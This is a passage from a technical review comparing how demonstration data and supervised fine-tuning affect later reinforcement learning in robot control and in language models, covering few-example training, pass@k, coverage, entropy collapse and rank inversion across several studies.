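|---|---|---|---|
| Four kitchen jobs | 19 | 100% | 0% to 39% |
| Moving an object by hand | 36 | 100% | 0% to 1% |
| Opening a door | 82 | 100% | 0% to 11% |

With gaps this large, a few test episodes would be enough to identify the regime. A small log of successful demonstrations for a hard task may therefore be one of the clearer cases for keeping the data. But the pre-trained policies also performed well below the demonstrations in the pen task, where the log held 846 successful episodes, so how hard it is to copy perfect demonstrations may matter more than how many there are. Even the kitchen log, with under 4,000 transitions, is over ten times the size of a log of 300.

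The average return also doesn't measure how much of the environment a log covers. Failed runs through a maze can cover more of it than a few perfect runs that all follow one route. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coverage matters and that their framework doesn't measure it. Their experiments also don't test keeping only the critic or only the policy, since every method either kept both networks or reset both.

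## Does the same pattern appear when language models are trained on a few examples before reinforcement learning?

The same pattern appears in part. As few as eight examples can make reinforcement learning much more effective for a language model, and training too long on examples can make it less effective, as in control. The causes mostly differ, though, because a language model has already had a great deal of training and usually learns without a critic.

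### From worked answers to reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train the model to copy worked answers to problems, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. For a problem x with worked answer y, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the loss as

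−Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is token number t and y_<t stands for all the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives the tokens of the worked answer higher probabilities. This is behavioural cloning with tokens as actions.

Reinforcement learning then uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or code with tests. Most of the studies below use the GRPO algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, typically 8 or 16, and each correct answer gets a reward. The update makes an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. The average replaces the critic, but as with the robot method RIPT-VLA, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

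The setting differs from control in other ways too. A model that skips the supervised stage still starts from weights trained on huge amounts of text rather than random ones. The examples are demonstrations of whole episodes, usually without rewards. In one study below, the worked answers had a median length of 518 tokens, so 300 of them would contain about 155,000 token choices. The model can also try the same problem repeatedly without breaking anything.

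### Tests with 8 to 1,000 examples

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested the smallest sets. They first gave OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, supervised training on 8 to 256 three-line examples of adding two numbers, with four passes over each set. Some sets contained correct sums and others nonsense such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then applied reinforcement learning using all 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The table shows how often the final model solved a GSM8K test problem in at least one of two attempts.

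| Supervised examples | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| 8 wrong sums | 69.3% |
| 8 correct sums | 60.9% |
| About 7,000 correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |

The examples with wrong sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so they must have taught it how to format its answers. Without examples, the model formatted its answers badly, and the grading program accepted only one exact format. The model already had most of the mathematical ability it needed. With 32 attempts per problem, even the version without examples solved 80% of the problems, and the other versions scored less than 10 points higher.

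The gap between eight wrong and eight correct sums is probably not meaningful, because every larger set of correct sums also beat the full solutions. It is also unclear why the full solutions did worse. They contained much more detailed reasoning, but training on them also took about 7,000 updates, compared with eight for the smallest sets.

Misra and colleagues also put errors into the full solutions. As the share of faulty solutions rose to 100%, the average score before reinforcement learning fell from 44% to 14%. After reinforcement learning, the average stayed within half a point of the score reached with correct solutions.

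*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) showed that supervised training on 1,000 examples can give a model a behaviour that reinforcement learning then strengthens. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Two models with three billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, started out equally poor at it, but after the same reinforcement learning Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

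From the start, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama for five passes on 1,000 solutions that showed these habits. Reinforcement learning then made Llama check and backtrack more often, and it caught up with Qwen. Training on solutions that showed the same habits but reached wrong final answers worked just as well.

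In the same experiment, a small set of examples did harm when it had empty or placeholder text where the reasoning should be. Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, and Qwen stopped trying out the habits it had started with. *MENLO* (2025) describes a similar failure in models that rate the quality of text in 47 languages. After supervised training without written reasoning, the models tended to copy a placeholder from the prompt instead of reasoning. Starting reinforcement learning from the best supervised model gave little or no improvement over skipping supervised training.

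Elsewhere, the benefit of a supervised stage before reinforcement learning ranges from small to essential. In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model that reads images and text started with an average score of 40.0 and reached 48.8 with reinforcement learning alone and 50.8 with a supervised stage first. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), one team found the supervised stage indispensable for complex web searches, where successes are very rare at first. Early successes were also rare in the robot tasks where demonstrations helped most.

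*Fortune* (2025), which trains models to write spreadsheet formulas, recommends about 500 good examples and warns that using many more can keep the model too close to its teacher. The number comes from the researchers' experience, not a systematic test.

### Equal on one try, different on many

A model's success rate on a single attempt, called pass@1, doesn't show how much it can learn from a group of attempts. Suppose model A solves 20% of questions every time and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 20%, but they differ in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With ten attempts, A still solves 20% of questions, while B solves 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

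When GRPO samples answers in groups of eight, A's answers are always all right or all wrong, so A learns nothing. B can learn from the 83% of its groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually generate n answers to a question, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 20 answers are correct, pass@10 is about 76%.

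Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a related measure, the coverage profile. It compares a model π̂ with a reference distribution π, such as the source of the training answers:

Cov_N = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

where the answer y comes from the reference. It is the share of reference answers that the model underrates by a factor of N or more, so lower is better. Unlike the concentrability coefficient C*, it doesn't depend on the single largest ratio.

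Suppose each question has one correct answer and the reference always gives it. For B, the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5 on every question, so Cov₁₀ is 0. For A, the ratio is infinite on 80% of questions, so Cov₁₀ is 0.8.

A lower supervised loss doesn't guarantee better coverage. Suppose a model C gives the correct answer 90% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 0.1% of the time on the tenth. Its average loss is 0.79, about half of B's 1.61. Yet its Cov₁₀ is 0.1, and with 32 attempts it solves 90% of questions while B solves 99.9%. The loss averages over all questions, so a very good fit on most of them can hide a few that the model almost never answers correctly.

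On a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the model's fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. They proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the best, to succeed. The connection between coverage and reinforcement learning is less well understood.

### When a better score leads to a worse result

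The clearest reversal comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model with three billion parameters. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained this model on worked answers to 5,000 problems and saved versions after different numbers of passes through the data. They then trained each version with GRPO on about 1,100 other problems. The table averages three runs. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.2.

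| Passes over the examples | pass@1 before reinforcement learning | Entropy before | Best pass@10 during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 0.227 | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 0.163 | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 0.156 | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 0.171 | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 0.120 | 48.1% |

The version with the best score before reinforcement learning had the worst result. The size of the gap is less certain, because each score is the highest reached at any point in training, measured on only 40 problems with 20 attempts each. In a final evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, pass@10 was 60% for the version trained for one pass and 55% for the version trained for 5.8 passes. Reinforcement learning had lowered pass@10 for all five versions, but most for the two with the longest supervised training.

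A larger coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, didn't show the reversal. Its pass@1 started between 35% and 41%, and its best pass@10 was between 86% and 89% whether it had made one pass over the training data or 5.8.

Aphale and Liu explain the difference by how often a group gives no signal. If each answer is correct with probability p, all eight answers in a group get the same reward with probability

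(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸.

Under the formula, more than half of the groups give no signal when the success rate p is below 8.3%. In one run, pass@1 for the Qwen version with 5.8 passes fell to 2% after 200 steps, a rate at which about 85% of groups give no signal. DeepSeek's success rate stayed far above 8.3%. The formula shows why the Qwen model had trouble recovering, but not why its success rate fell from the initial 18.7%, at which four-fifths of the groups should have been useful.

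Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found similar problems with much larger sets, from 10,000 to 500,000 examples. In one comparison, a model trained repeatedly on the same examples scored 5 points higher before reinforcement learning than a model trained on more varied examples without repetition, but about 6 points lower afterwards. But some repetition can help. For the same amount of supervised training, two passes over half of the examples usually gave a better final result than one pass over all of them.

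In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained EvoLM-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on maths solutions for up to 32 passes. They averaged its scores over eight tests. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 9.1 to 17.0 after two passes, but only from 10.0 to 14.9 after 32. On tool-use tasks with a larger model, the difference after reinforcement learning was about two points.

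A higher score before reinforcement learning went with a better final result in one study but not in two others. For Llama models, Kang and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse) between pass@1 before reinforcement learning and the final result. Aphale and Liu measured −0.75 for Qwen, and Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation.

Two other measures, pass@64 and the loss on held-out examples, better predicted the final ranking of Kang and colleagues' Llama models, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.94 respectively. But pass@64 isn't reliable everywhere. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, it barely differed between the Qwen versions.

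A model with low loss can also have an obvious fault. In *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to search through images, versions with lower supervised loss often got stuck repeating the same steps. The researchers therefore chose the starting model by running each version on 20 held-out problems.

### Is lost variety the cause?

The usual explanation is overconfidence. As supervised training continues, the model puts more of its probability on one answer, so a group of attempts contains fewer alternatives. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that success over many attempts falls with further training because the model assigns very high probability to some wrong answers and keeps repeating them. In EvoLM-4B, entropy fell from 0.184 after two passes to 0.024 after 32.

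Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in the answers themselves. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) estimates that a model's answers to a prompt fell from about 3.4 distinct kinds to 1.8 over several training stages, although their wording stayed as varied as before. Supervised training isn't the only cause, since *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning also reduces variety.

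Some results support a causal link between how varied a model's outputs remain after supervised training and how much it later gains from reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) changes the supervised stage to preserve more of that variety. The resulting model improved slowly at first during reinforcement learning, then overtook a model with ordinary supervised training.

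But more entropy isn't enough. Aphale and Liu retrained the Qwen model with label smoothing, which moves some probability to all other tokens. This raised pass@1 to 60%, the highest starting score in the study, yet the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning was only 21%. They suggest that most of the added probability went to useless tokens. If so, success depends on whether the alternatives include plausible correct answers, which is closer to coverage than to entropy.

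### Where the comparison with control holds

A narrow starting policy causes almost the same problem in language models. If a model never writes a certain kind of solution, reinforcement learning can't reward it. Posterior Behavioral Cloning addresses the same problem in control. In both settings, a policy's score before online learning also doesn't reliably predict its score afterwards.

Li and colleagues extend their three regimes to language models. They argue that a strong model's answers are often about as good as the examples it was trained to copy, which may be why many developers discard the examples before reinforcement learning. On hard reasoning problems, the model's answers can be much worse than the examples, and replaying the examples during reinforcement learning has helped. Their experiments were all on control tasks, so their account of language models is an interpretation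 of other people's results.

GRPO has no critic, so it avoids the overrated actions, runaway values and downward spiral that a pre-trained critic can cause. The amount of data repetition also differs greatly. Aphale and Liu's model lost performance after fewer than six passes over its examples, whereas Hussing and colleagues' lightest priming replayed each transition about 6,400 times. Knowing a safe number of updates for one setting therefore doesn't help much in choosing one for the other.

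Lost plasticity is a closer comparison, but the evidence is incomplete. Liu, Liu and colleagues took the model trained for 32 passes, averaged its weights with those of the original model, and restored a small share of neurons to their original values. This resembles "shrink and perturb", but moves the weights towards the original model instead of random values. The procedure lowered the average score from 10.0 to 5.4, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.5. Among the four starting points they compared on these tests, the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring swapped ranks after reinforcement learning.

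The repair changed both the model's weights and its behaviour, so it can't show which had been the obstacle. Huang, Qing and colleagues separated the two in control tasks, but none of these language-model studies did.

The analogy between language models and agents that start with random weights is weakest for the success with eight examples. Those examples taught OLMo-2-1B a format for presenting abilities it mostly had already, and an agent with random weights has no such abilities. A robot controlled by a large vision-language-action model is a better match for the language model, since it can also start reinforcement learning with very little data, just one demonstration of a new task.
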